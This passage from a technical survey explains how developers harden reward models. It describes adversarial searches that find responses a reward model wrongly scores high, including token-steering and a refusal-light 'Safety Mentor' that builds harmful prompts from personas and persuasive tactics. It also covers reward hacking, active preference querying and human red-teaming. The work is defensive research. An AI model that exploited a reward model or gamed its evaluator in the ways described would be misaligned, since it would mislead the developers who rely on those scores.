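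The 24% in the table differs sharply from the other results. Bukharin and colleagues caution that a language model used as a judge may wrongly rate the same responses highly as the reward model does, so the attack success rates it measures can be too low. Llama 405B, the judge, comes from the same model family as the target in that row, which might explain why it missed so many failures that people saw. Developers who relied on that judge alone would have concluded that the 70B model was fairly robust.

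Each target reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with meaningless text in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly for the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. A list of one model's known failures is therefore a poor substitute for a new search on another.

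The experiment's design partly explains why the attacks didn't transfer between the two models. When the researchers attacked the 340B model, they used the 70B model as R₂, so the adversary earned its reward for responses that the 70B model scored low. Those responses were unlikely to fool the 70B model too. The attack on the 70B model is better evidence against transfer, because it used an in-house model as R₂ and its responses still didn't fool the 340B model.

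### From failures to training data

Bukharin and colleagues turn a failure into a comparison by pairing the adversary's response, labeled as rejected, with one from the starting policy, labeled as chosen. They use a starting-policy response that the target scores above average for that prompt, to avoid labeling a bad answer as chosen. They select pairs in which the target still scores the adversary's response higher, so the target ranks every added pair opposite to its label. No person checks the labels, so the method depends on the adversary's responses really being worse.

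They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they attack the new model, add the failures they find and train again. After two rounds the attack no longer works, so they stop. This is a sensible stopping rule for this adversary, though a different search might still succeed.

In the synthetic experiment, about 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best final policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. Gains also levelled off after two rounds. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained on its hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point and did better with a language model judge than policies trained on the ordinary one. Here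 too the gains levelled off, as high-strength adversarial training produced no significant improvement over medium strength.

The main benefit came later in policy training. With human preference data, policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional reward model. In the synthetic experiment, the best policy trained on a hardened reward model was only slightly better than the best conventional one. The larger difference was that its quality didn't collapse with further training. A developer who can measure true quality and stop at the right moment would gain little, but most can't measure it reliably, so they benefit from a reward model that tolerates longer training.

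RRM (robust reward model), a competing method, did well with much less compute for search. It adds training comparisons between a response to the prompt and a random response from another prompt. Training with Adv-RM was more stable, but Bukharin and colleagues call RRM a strong baseline and point out that developers could use both.

Adversarial training took a total of 672 GPU-hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for conventional training. Training a reward model took 32 GPU-hours, and training either a policy or an adversary took 192. Each round requires training a new adversary and a new reward model, so it takes 224 GPU-hours, as much as the whole conventional process. Training the adversary accounts for most of the added computation, so developers have a reason to look for search methods that don't need one.

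### Steering a response word by word

Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) introduces REFORM, which uses the target reward model to steer a policy as it generates text, rather than training an adversary by reinforcement learning. REFORM searches for both good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores, whereas Adv-RM searches only for the latter.

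In this method, a response counts as a failure if it clearly belongs to a known class, preferred or not preferred, and the reward model gives it a score that contradicts that class. To make the class clear, the method generates responses with two policies: one aligned with the preference data, whose responses should be good, and one trained on the same data with every preference reversed, whose responses should be bad.

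To meet the other condition, they interfere with the choice of each token, the word or fragment that a language model adds at each step. The program takes the five tokens that the policy considers most probable, attaches each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the results. When the aligned policy is writing, the program picks the token with the lowest value of

score with this token − α × log(probability of this token)

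When the misaligned policy is writing, it picks the token that maximizes the score plus α × log(probability). A larger α keeps the text closer to what the policy would normally write.

Suppose the aligned policy is halfway through an answer. A plain continuation has probability 0.6 and would bring the score to 1.2, while an odd one has probability 0.1 and would bring the score to 0.1. When α is 0.5, their values are 1.46 and 1.25, and the program picks the odd continuation because its value is lower. When α is 1, the values are 1.71 and 2.40, so the program picks the plain one.

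This procedure uses a model trained on complete responses to score unfinished text, which Pathmanathan and Huang accept as theoretically imperfect but workable. When they raised the limit from five tokens to ten or more, the procedure found more bad responses with high scores, but the text was less readable.

Other methods rely on someone guessing what might mislead a reward model, for example by asking a strong language model to vary particular attributes of a response. In Pathmanathan and Huang's tests, attribute-based prompting and random changes found bad responses with high scores but had little success with good responses that scored too low, while REFORM found both. An earlier workshop version of the paper reports that the search exploited a weakness in handling several languages when the target was a Qwen model, although Pathmanathan and Huang hadn't told the program to try other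 languages. It did not do this when the target was Mistral 7B.

The results of such a search can be hard to interpret. In one published example, the original pair of answers both helped with a request to commit a crime, and the reward model scored them 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM generated a variant that refused the request, with erratic spelling and capitalization, and the model scored it −1.21. That low score is a failure if safety decides the ranking, but it is unclear from the example whether the refusal, the garbled text or both caused it.

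### The REFORM training mix and its results

REFORM generates variants for only 5% of the training pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang choose the pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already ranks correctly with the most confidence, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what it learns. They keep a good variant only if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad variant only if it scores above the original chosen one. The new pairs therefore have high loss, unlike the pairs they came from, and training on them changes the scores a lot.

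This raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and from 73,907 to 81,297 in BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Both increases are 10%, which matches adding two new pairs for every selected pair. RRM used eight times the original number of pairs in the same comparison.

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter the preferred responses in the test data in four ways: adding needless length, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. They measured how much each change lowered the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly. On average, REFORM's reward model lost less accuracy than the ordinary reward model or the one trained with RRM, though it did somewhat worse on capitalisation than on the other changes.

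Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test used 512 examples, so the net loss was about three and nine pairs, and the true drop could be close to zero or a few points. The low starting accuracy is a bigger concern, because a reward model that misranks about a third of ordinary pairs has many errors besides those REFORM is designed to find.

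A language model judge rated policies trained with the new reward model about as readable as before and slightly less harmful. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model that tolerates odd spelling or padding won't lead a policy to produce them as long as the policy stays close to a starting model that doesn't write that way. The defence therefore depends partly on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a policy trained with a weak penalty might be less safe.

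The paper first appeared in 2025 under another title. In the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a language-processing conference, Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35–45% on average, and they cover both Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. If the percentage refers to the loss of accuracy under the four changes, a 40% improvement would turn a 20% loss into a 12% loss.

The ACL abstract also describes the repair as fine-tuning the reward model on the failures. But when Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned an existing reward model on only the new pairs, its ordinary accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5%, close to guessing. They reached the 67.0% by retraining from scratch on the old and new pairs together.

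### Prompts on which both models fail

Adv-RM and REFORM take their prompts from existing datasets and vary the responses, so neither is designed to find a new kind of request that the reward model handles badly. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for prompts on which the policy and the reward model both fail.

The adversary, called a Safety Mentor, is an 8-billion-parameter language model modified so that it rarely refuses. It builds each prompt from a harmful topic, a persona for the person asking, a task and a persuasive tactic, and must make the combination coherent. The published scheme has 6 categories of topic, 10 of persona, 8 of task and 12 of tactic, which give 5,760 combinations, and each category contains several specific choices. The Safety Mentor also writes one harmful and one safe response to every prompt. A separate classifier discards prompts that aren't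 harmful.

Liang and colleagues then run two tests. The policy answers the prompt, and a language model judge rates how harmful the answer is from 0 to 5. Meanwhile, the reward model scores the harmful response against the safe one. The results determine the repair:

| | Policy answers safely | Policy gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores harmful content low | No repair | Retrain the policy |
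| Reward model scores harmful content high | Retrain the reward model | Retrain the reward model, then the policy |

The search starts with 500 rounds of uniform sampling. After that, whenever an attack succeeds, the program raises the weight of each component that contributed to it:

new weight = old weight × (1 + 0.2 × harm rating/5 + 0.2 × reward score/40)

The last fraction can't exceed 1. The program caps each weight at 0.15, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if a component with weight 0.05 contributes to an answer with a harm rating of 5 and a reward score of 20, its weight rises to 0.065. The program also raises the weight of the component's whole category, because related components may work too.

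Adaptive sampling improved the data used for repair. After repair with adaptively sampled prompts, the policy gave a fully safe answer to 95% of the requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 88% after repair with uniformly sampled ones. On StrongREJECT, a similar set, the rates were 97% and 91%.

### Why the reward model comes first

The order of repair matters most for prompts on which both models fail. Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, and the reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points above the refusal. Training would raise the harmful share to 45%, according to the formula for the best policy with β at 1. If developers first repair the reward model so that it scores the harmful answer 2 points below the refusal, the same training lowers the share to 1.5%. Repairing the reward model without retraining the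 policy would leave the share at 10%.

Liang and colleagues also tried skipping the first step, repairing the reward model, and trained the policy on their prompts with the original one. They did not test the two steps in reverse order. The policy trained with the original reward model answered safely on 86% of HarmBench and 94% of StrongREJECT, compared with 95% and 97% for the full procedure. The comparison isn't exact, since the reduced version used 3,000 prompts and the full one 4,000 samples. The results suggest that repairing the reward model helps, but that the original could already teach the policy a great deal.

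The repair data includes ordinary comparisons about helpfulness and examples of harmless requests that look dangerous. The rate of wrongful refusals rose from 7% before safety training to 10% with the full procedure, and to 19% when the harmless requests that look dangerous were left out.

Targeted data was also more efficient than general safety data. With 2,000 samples from the search, the policy reached 91% on HarmBench, compared with 88% using 10,800 pairs from a general safety dataset. The reward model's average on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 93.2% to 97.6%, while its chat and reasoning scores barely changed.

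A new search against the repaired system found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. Liang and colleagues conclude that most clear-cut weaknesses were gone and that the remaining failures were often ambiguous. The first conclusion holds only for weaknesses that this scheme can express. ARES covers single text requests, so it doesn't test long conversations, images, tool use, or attacks that append strings of apparently meaningless characters.

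One pass of ARES took about 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 104 GPU-hours: 72 for the search, 20 for the reward model and 12 for the policy. One Adv-RM round used more than twice as many, but ARES used much smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters in the policy and 4 billion in the reward model, and it doesn't train its adversary. Larger models would probably take more GPU-hours.

### Adversaries that keep learning

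Adv-RM works in rounds, and the reward model stays fixed while the adversary learns. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead trains the two against each other repeatedly. A process reward model evaluates individual steps of reasoning. The adversary, a generator, tries to write a wrong step that the model will accept. It receives +1 if it succeeds, 0 if the model catches the error and −1 if the step is correct. The −1 discourages the generator from writing correct steps.

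The process reward model earns its own reward for classifying steps correctly. A program decides which steps are correct by comparing them with a reference solution, checking details such as numbers, names and the order of operations. The program doesn't use a language model, so the generator can't win by fooling a second language model. But the check requires a reference solution, and few requests for advice or conversation have one. It might also reject a valid step that uses a different method from the reference.

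*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate detector. A policy called the Hacker searches for weaknesses in a frozen reward model, while an Auditor learns to recognise exploitative responses from the numbers the reward model computes internally before it produces a score. This could help when the score looks normal but the computation behind it doesn't. Beigi and colleagues also report that both attacks and defences transfer to some extent between domains, whereas Bukharin and colleagues saw no transfer between reward models.

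Developers could also update the reward model continuously as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, APO, as an alternating game in which the reward model adapts to the policy's latest outputs without new human annotation at every step. The survey warns that adaptation is not enough if the policy and the reward model settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect, such as outputs that the updated reward model accepts but people would still reject. It also cites an experiment in which reward signals that a model generated for itself often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, as evidence that developers still need human preference data from outside the loop.

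### What each search can vary and what it assumes

| Search | What it varies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Whole responses to existing prompts | The second reward model is right about responses it scores very low |
| REFORM | Tokens within responses to existing training prompts | The aligned policy writes good responses and the misaligned one bad responses |
| ARES | Prompts built from listed components | The list contains the relevant harms, and the judge recognises them |
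| Process reward model game | Individual steps of reasoning | A program can check each step against a reference solution |

The difference matters for a gap like concealed risk, where advice leaves out a danger. ARES would probably miss this gap when the request is innocent. Asking which savings account to choose isn't a harmful request, so the classifier would discard the prompt before it reached either model. REFORM could use that prompt if it were in the training data, but it would find a hidden fee only if mentioning or omitting the fee were among the five most probable continuations at the relevant point in the response.

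Adv-RM can find the gap without a list if its two reward models have learned different weights for concealed risk. Suppose the target scores responses as h + 0.5c and the second model as h − 0.5c, where h is helpfulness and c is concealed risk, both measured relative to an ordinary answer. A response with h = −1 and c = 3 gets 0.5 from the target and −2.5 from the second model. With λ at 10, the adversary's reward is 25.5. The response's true reward, h − c, is −4, so Adv-RM would correctly label it as worse than the ordinary answer.

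If the two models had happened to learn the opposite weights, the adversary would score the same 25.5 with a response where h = −1 and c = −3. This less helpful answer with an unusually clear warning has a true reward of 2, yet Adv-RM would label it as the worse one. In both cases, the search finds the feature that the data left undetermined. Neither model contains the information needed to tell which has the right sign, but a few well-chosen questions to people could supply it.

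## Choosing which cases to put to people

A few answers from people could determine the sign of the concealed-risk weight, but in practice developers have many more possible questions than they can ask. Choosing good ones also takes work, because a program has to generate and score candidate cases, or a skilled person has to write them.

As a rough calculation, suppose a reward model needs N randomly chosen comparisons to reach some level of accuracy, but only n well-chosen ones. If each human judgment costs c, choosing the comparisons saves money if it adds less than c × (N/n − 1) to the cost of each one. For example, a selection rule that halves the number of judgments saves money if it adds less than c per comparison.

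### Uncertain, close and lopsided pairs

In active learning, developers use the current model to help choose which cases to label next. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to comparisons between responses. It scores each response with an ensemble of small networks that share one frozen language model. The score r is the average of their predictions, and the standard deviation s measures how much those predictions vary. The true score plausibly lies between r − ks and r + ks, where the developers choose k.

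For responses A and B, let d = r_A − r_B be the predicted gap and u = k(s_A + s_B) the combined uncertainty. The probability that a rater prefers A then lies between σ(d − u) and σ(d + u). An older method, InfoMax, asks about the pair with the widest range:

InfoMax value = σ(d + u) − σ(d − u)

DeltaUCB, a new method from the same paper, uses only the top of the range, σ(d + u). It picks pairs in which one response might be far better than the other. Three invented pairs show the difference:

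| Pair | d | u | InfoMax value | DeltaUCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, networks agree | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Close, networks disagree | 0 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Lopsided, some disagreement | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

InfoMax picks the second pair and DeltaUCB the third. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for asking about pairs with nearly equal rewards because they are the most ambiguous. That criterion alone would not distinguish between the first two pairs.

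The Bradley–Terry formula helps show when close pairs are worth asking about. The information that one comparison gives about a feature's weight is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in that feature. Suppose again that the true weights are 1 for helpfulness and −1 for concealed risk, and that developers already know the weight for helpfulness.

| Difference in helpfulness | Difference in risk | True reward gap | Information about the risk weight |
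|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |

The most informative question is a comparison between two very different responses with nearly equal scores, one of them much more helpful and much riskier. Comparing two near-copies with nearly equal scores gives about 1/900 as much information. A program that selects questions only by the size of the score gap treats both comparisons the same, and it may well use all its questions on near-copies.

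### Selection compared with random choice

Melikidze and colleagues tested nine selection rules on the prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models from 12 families wrote responses, and each rule selected a pair. In most cases, a language model judged the pair in place of a human. They trained a new reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the model they started from scored 0.290. They also trained policies on the same data and averaged the policies' gains over four benchmarks.

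| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain of the reward model | Gain of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Always the same large and small model | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as noise. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain pairs gave no clear gain over random choice for reward models and was worse for policies. Double Thompson sampling, which looks for the best responses and so often compares two strong ones, did worse than random choice on both, while DeltaUCB did better than random choice on both. They suggest that a large difference in quality gives a cleaner training signal than an ambiguous comparison. The judge may also have contributed, because it rated each response separately,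 and small errors in two ratings can easily reverse the order of a close pair.

The paper claims that active selection can match other methods with a sixth of the data. That holds for policies, where 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. But reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of using the full dataset without active selection. By the calculation above, it would be worth spending up to half the price of a judgment on choosing each question for a reward model, and up to five times the price for a policy. Part of that money goes on generating 30 responses per prompt, whereas random choice needs only two.

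Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain from active selection. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy wrote several responses at each step, and a judge model labelled some of the pairs. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward that the policy's own probabilities imply. It did about as well as random selection on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, but each cycle took about 20 times as long.

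Active selection did make training more stable for one model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. Developers who need to avoid failed runs might choose active selection for this reason, although the stronger models showed much smaller differences.

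The two papers may disagree because their methods selected from different pools of responses. Both DeltaUCB and the method that Oh and colleagues tested favour large gaps, but DeltaUCB selected from the responses of 30 models and the other method from those of one. Responses from a single policy tend to be similar, so there is less to gain by choosing among them. This explanation is tentative because Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on policies of up to 7 billion parameters, and did not train reward models.

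Neither experiment measured whether selection finds a particular coverage gap, which may be too rare to change an average benchmark score. Random choice is weakest at finding rare gaps. If one candidate pair in 10,000 exposes the gap, 1,000 random questions have a 90% chance of missing it. An uncertainty rule would find such a pair if the networks disagree about it. But networks that share frozen features and training data can make the same mistake. Their disagreement would then be small, and the rule would probably miss the pair.

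### Asking about behaviour before it happens

A rule that selects from existing responses can't cover behaviour that no system has produced yet. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which generates such behaviour. A program first learns from recorded behaviour which situations can occur and how one leads to the next. It then composes short hypothetical trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program trains an ensemble of reward models on the labels and composes new trajectories. An agent acts on the learned rewards only after the user is satisfied with them.

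To compose a question, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under what the program has learned about the environment, and λ sets how much realism counts. J takes four forms in turn:

| J is highest for trajectories with | Purpose of asking |
|---|---|
| High predicted reward | To find bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly |
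| Low predicted reward | To add examples of unsafe states and check the model's idea of them |
| High ensemble disagreement | To get labels that are likely to change the model's predictions |
| Little similarity to earlier questions | To cover the range of behaviour, especially while the other measures are unreliable |

The disagreement measure is the average KL divergence between each model's prediction and the ensemble's average prediction. If one of two models puts the chance that a state is unsafe at 90% and the other at 10%, the measure is 0.37. If both put it at 50%, the measure is zero, although the average prediction is 50% in both cases. The rule therefore selects states where the models' predictions differ and skips those where every model gives the same uncertain prediction, even if a user could easily label them.

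Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task with a goal in the lower left corner and a trap in the upper right. The agent started near the goal in training but in the far corner in the test, where it had to get around the trap. Two comparison methods were limited to feedback on places the agent reached in training, which never included the trap. Their agents crashed in 75% of test runs and never succeeded. ReQueST obtained feedback on positions inside the trap without sending the agent there. Its reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

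The researchers designed this task to be hard for the comparison methods, so the result is better evidence of how ReQueST works than of how much it usually gains. In a stricter comparison, where the rival method drew random situations from the same learned model of the environment, ReQueST learned faster in the navigation task and in recognising handwritten digits, and did significantly better in a car-racing game. Much of the benefit in the navigation task seems to come from being able to ask about unvisited states, with a smaller part from choosing which ones to ask about.

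How realistic the questions should be depended on the task. The navigation task needed unrestricted questions, because realistic ones would never have reached the trap. In the racing game, the most realistic questions worked best, and Reddy and colleagues point out that strange images can be hard for a user to interpret. The same trade-off probably applies to invented conversations. An adversary that writes stranger prompts may find more errors, but raters' answers about those prompts may be poor evidence of what users would want.

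The users in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward, so the experiments didn't test whether the questions would confuse people. The learned model of the environment also limits which questions ReQueST can generate. In the digit task, the researchers had trained that model on all ten digits, including the five that were missing from the training environment. Otherwise, ReQueST might not have been able to draw those five. Hypothetical questions are most worth the effort when a real failure would be dangerous and developers already have a good simulator.

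### Choosing the task that a person performs

People also reveal preferences through what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, but behaviour in a single task fits infinitely many reward functions. A commuter who takes the same fast, quiet road every day may care about speed or about quiet, and watching more of the same trips won't show which.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant added to every state. Any other difference changes the optimal behaviour in some task, so an agent that can choose which tasks to observe can find that difference.

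The proof uses a binary search. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state with reward zero. The agent adds a known task reward to each state and observes whether the person stays. Suppose a state's reward is −0.6, and the agent knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.

| Added reward | Total | Person | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | Leaves | Reward is at most 0 |
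| 0.5 | −0.1 | Leaves | Reward is at most −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | Stays | Reward is at least −0.75 |

Each task halves the remaining range, so seven tasks are enough to estimate the reward to within 0.01. In general, the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. This number doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows what the person would do from every starting state, and the agent can search all of them at once.

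The theorem requires that the person always acts optimally, that their underlying reward stays the same across tasks, and that the agent can set the task rewards freely. The first assumption matters most for human judgments. In the concealed-risk example, developers could make the riskier answer more and more helpful until people switched to it. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, they pick the better option only 52.5% of the time when the two options' rewards differ by 0.1. Developers would then need about 1,080 judgments for a 95% chance that the majority is right. The search needs many more judgments in its last steps than in its early ones, so it is a good way to learn a weight's sign and rough size.

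Amin and colleagues also consider an agent that can't choose its tasks. For each task it proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal loses more than ε. With d unknown reward parameters, each between −1 and 1, their algorithm makes at most

2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

mistakes. The agent keeps a set of plausible rewards and acts on the one at its centre, and each correction cuts away part of the set. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. No algorithm can avoid a number that grows in proportion to d × log(1/ε) in the worst case.

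This bound limits the number of mistakes, but not when they occur. A system may handle familiar tasks correctly for years without learning anything about the parameters those tasks don't involve, then fail on the first unfamiliar task. Developers who rely on passive data face the same risk. Amin and colleagues show that an agent can still identify the reward in a fixed environment if it chooses the task rewards, provided that the available behaviours differ in every relevant direction. The comparisons in a user log must meet a similar condition.

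Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical rule for choosing the next environment. For each candidate, they find the smallest average regret any policy can achieve over the rewards that still seem plausible, and they pick the environment where this value is largest. Suppose people are equally likely to like or dislike concealed risk. A choice between two answers with the same risk has zero regret, so there is no reason to ask about it. If a safe answer is worth 0 and a risky one is worth either 1 or −1, every policy has an average regret of 0.5, so the question is worth asking.

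Uncertainty that never affects a decision can increase ensemble disagreement, but it does not increase this measure. Under this rule, questioning can stop when the largest regret is zero, because the average of the plausible rewards then gives the best behaviour in every available environment, assuming the true reward is among them.

In one experiment, a simulated expert walked to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. When the program moved obstacles between rounds, it located all three goals after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Random obstacles didn't achieve this, partly because they made some mazes impossible to solve.

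Random variation did better in four larger control tasks. Every method used 50 demonstrations in total, and the researchers tested the learned rewards in environments that the expert had never entered. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 12 | 71 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 34 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 |
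| HalfCheetah | 16 ± 7 | 40 ± 11 | 35 ± 13 |
| Swimmer | 44 ± 8 | 53 ± 5 | 69 ± 12 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the scores are 36.5 with one environment, 50.5 with several random ones and 56.8 with chosen ones. Most of the gain comes from using several random environments, and the standard errors make the further gain from choosing them somewhat uncertain. Choosing also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Developers who currently collect all their judgments in one setting should probably add random variety first, then use a selection rule if important differences still don't appear.

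### People as adversaries

Before automated adversaries worked well, researchers paid people to look for failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe one such project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a classifier to detect whether the next sentence of a story introduces an injury, and used it to filter the output of a story-writing model. Like a reward model, the classifier scores text in place of a person and can be wrong about cases it hasn't seen.

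Contractors first wrote deceptive examples by hand, producing 1,492 training examples. GPT-3, an early large language model, then paraphrased the successful ones, which added 12,514. For the last 4,904, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested substitutes that would lower it. A contractor could submit an example if it seemed to describe an injury and the classifier scored it below 0.05. Other people checked the labels.

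The researchers removed one ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so each classifier trained on 166,210 examples. Any improvement therefore came from the kind of example and not from the number. They measured robustness by how long contractors took to find a new failure:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
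| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a contractor with the tool could still find one in under half an hour. On ordinary text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the training did no harm on ordinary text, but with so few misses, a benefit or a small loss would have been hard to detect. The low miss rate also depended on a strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless text.

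Failures found in the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, which suggests that they were old weaknesses the training had not fixed and that the training had created few new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder, with injuries implied more often than described. One researcher made this judgment after rating ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

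As the classifier improved, contractors tended to find borderline cases, while the researchers, who used the same tool with different strategies, found more blatant ones. So when attackers take longer to find cases, the classifier may have improved, or the attackers may have run out of ideas. Developers who hire human adversaries would benefit from recruiting people who think differently from one another and changing the group between rounds.

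Human search is expensive. About 3,040 of the tool-assisted training examples actually contained an injury. At 13 to 26 minutes each, finding that many takes roughly 660 to 1,320 hours of paid work, not counting the time to check labels. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model as the adversary but failed. Three years later, Bukharin and colleagues trained one that found failures in large reward models. Ziegler and colleagues say their comparison of successive rounds is similar to a 2021 study by Wallace and colleagues, *Analyzing dynamic adversarial training data in the limit*.

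People are still worth paying where an automated search has no reliable substitute for human judgment. An expert can recognise that medical advice that seems sound leaves out a dangerous interaction, even if every available judge model would miss it. It might be efficient to have experts find the first few failures of a new kind and then have a program produce variations, as GPT-3 did with the contractors' examples.

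### New judgments after the policy has moved

Policy training changes which cases matter, so developers can also collect judgments in rounds, a method called iterated preference collection. They train the policy, ask people to compare its new outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. This can help in the earlier example, where an odd type of response makes up one in 1,000 outputs and the reward model scores it 5 points too high. The table gives the expected number of pairs, out of 500, that compare an odd response with an ordinary one.

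| Current policy | Share of odd responses | Both responses from the current policy | One from the current policy, one from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Trained with β = 1 | 13% | 113 | 65 |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 96% | 42 | 478 |

After moderate training, 500 judgments contain over 100 times as much evidence about the error as before training. If the policy moves much further, most new pairs compare two odd responses, so the judgments don't reveal whether people like that type of response. Developers can avoid this by collecting judgments before the policy has moved far, or by pairing its new responses with some from the starting policy.

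Fresh cases help only if whoever labels them recognises what is wrong. In an experiment by Oh and colleagues, when a small, weak model called DeBERTa supplied the labels, policies often won more than 90% of DeBERTa's comparisons with the starting model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. With stronger judges, the reported wins were smaller and accuracy fell less. The responses were new at every step, but the judge was fixed, so nothing corrected its errors.

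This is evidence against relying on repeated rounds with an unchanging automated judge. It doesn't show how well repeated rounds with people work, and people would probably have noticed the worst of these collapses quickly. A sensible compromise is to let a judge model label most pairs in each round, reserve some human labeling for the outputs whose scores have risen most, and stop training if people disagree with the judge about those outputs.

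### Responses that differ enough

Every method so far needs responses that differ in ways people care about. DeltaQwen, the rule in the last row of the table of selection rules, always pairs a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumes the larger model's response is better. Policies trained on these pairs improved more than those trained under any other rule, but the reward model improved far less than one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. A reward model trained only on such pairs could succeed by recognising the larger model's style, which would be little use for ranking two responses from other models.

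Drawing more responses from the same policy may not provide the missing variety. Suppose a policy gives bold financial advice 95% of the time and cautious advice 5% of the time. Two independent responses differ in boldness only 9.5% of the time, so about 95 of 1,000 comparisons could show which kind people prefer, and if many users prefer caution, most of them never get to choose it.

Negatively correlated sampling makes each response less likely to resemble the others in its set. A developer might ask the language model for several answers at once, each reflecting a different priority. If every pair contained one bold and one cautious answer, all 1,000 comparisons would provide evidence about which kind people prefer. The Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, uses this approach to capture preferences that similar responses can't reveal. Melikidze and colleagues used a simpler method,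 telling each of their 30 models to follow a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty or helpfulness.

Asking a language model for varied responses can introduce a new correlation. A model told to be cautious may also write longer answers with more disclaimers, so caution and length would vary together, as features often do in user logs. Asking for a short and a long version of both the bold and the cautious answer would separate the effects of caution and length, but it requires four responses instead of two.

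## Deciding the right answer for a difficult case

A difficult case closes a coverage gap only if its label is right. Wrong labels do more harm in a gap than in ordinary data, because the new comparisons may be the only training data the reward model has there. In ordinary data, thousands of similar comparisons can outweigh one careless judgment.

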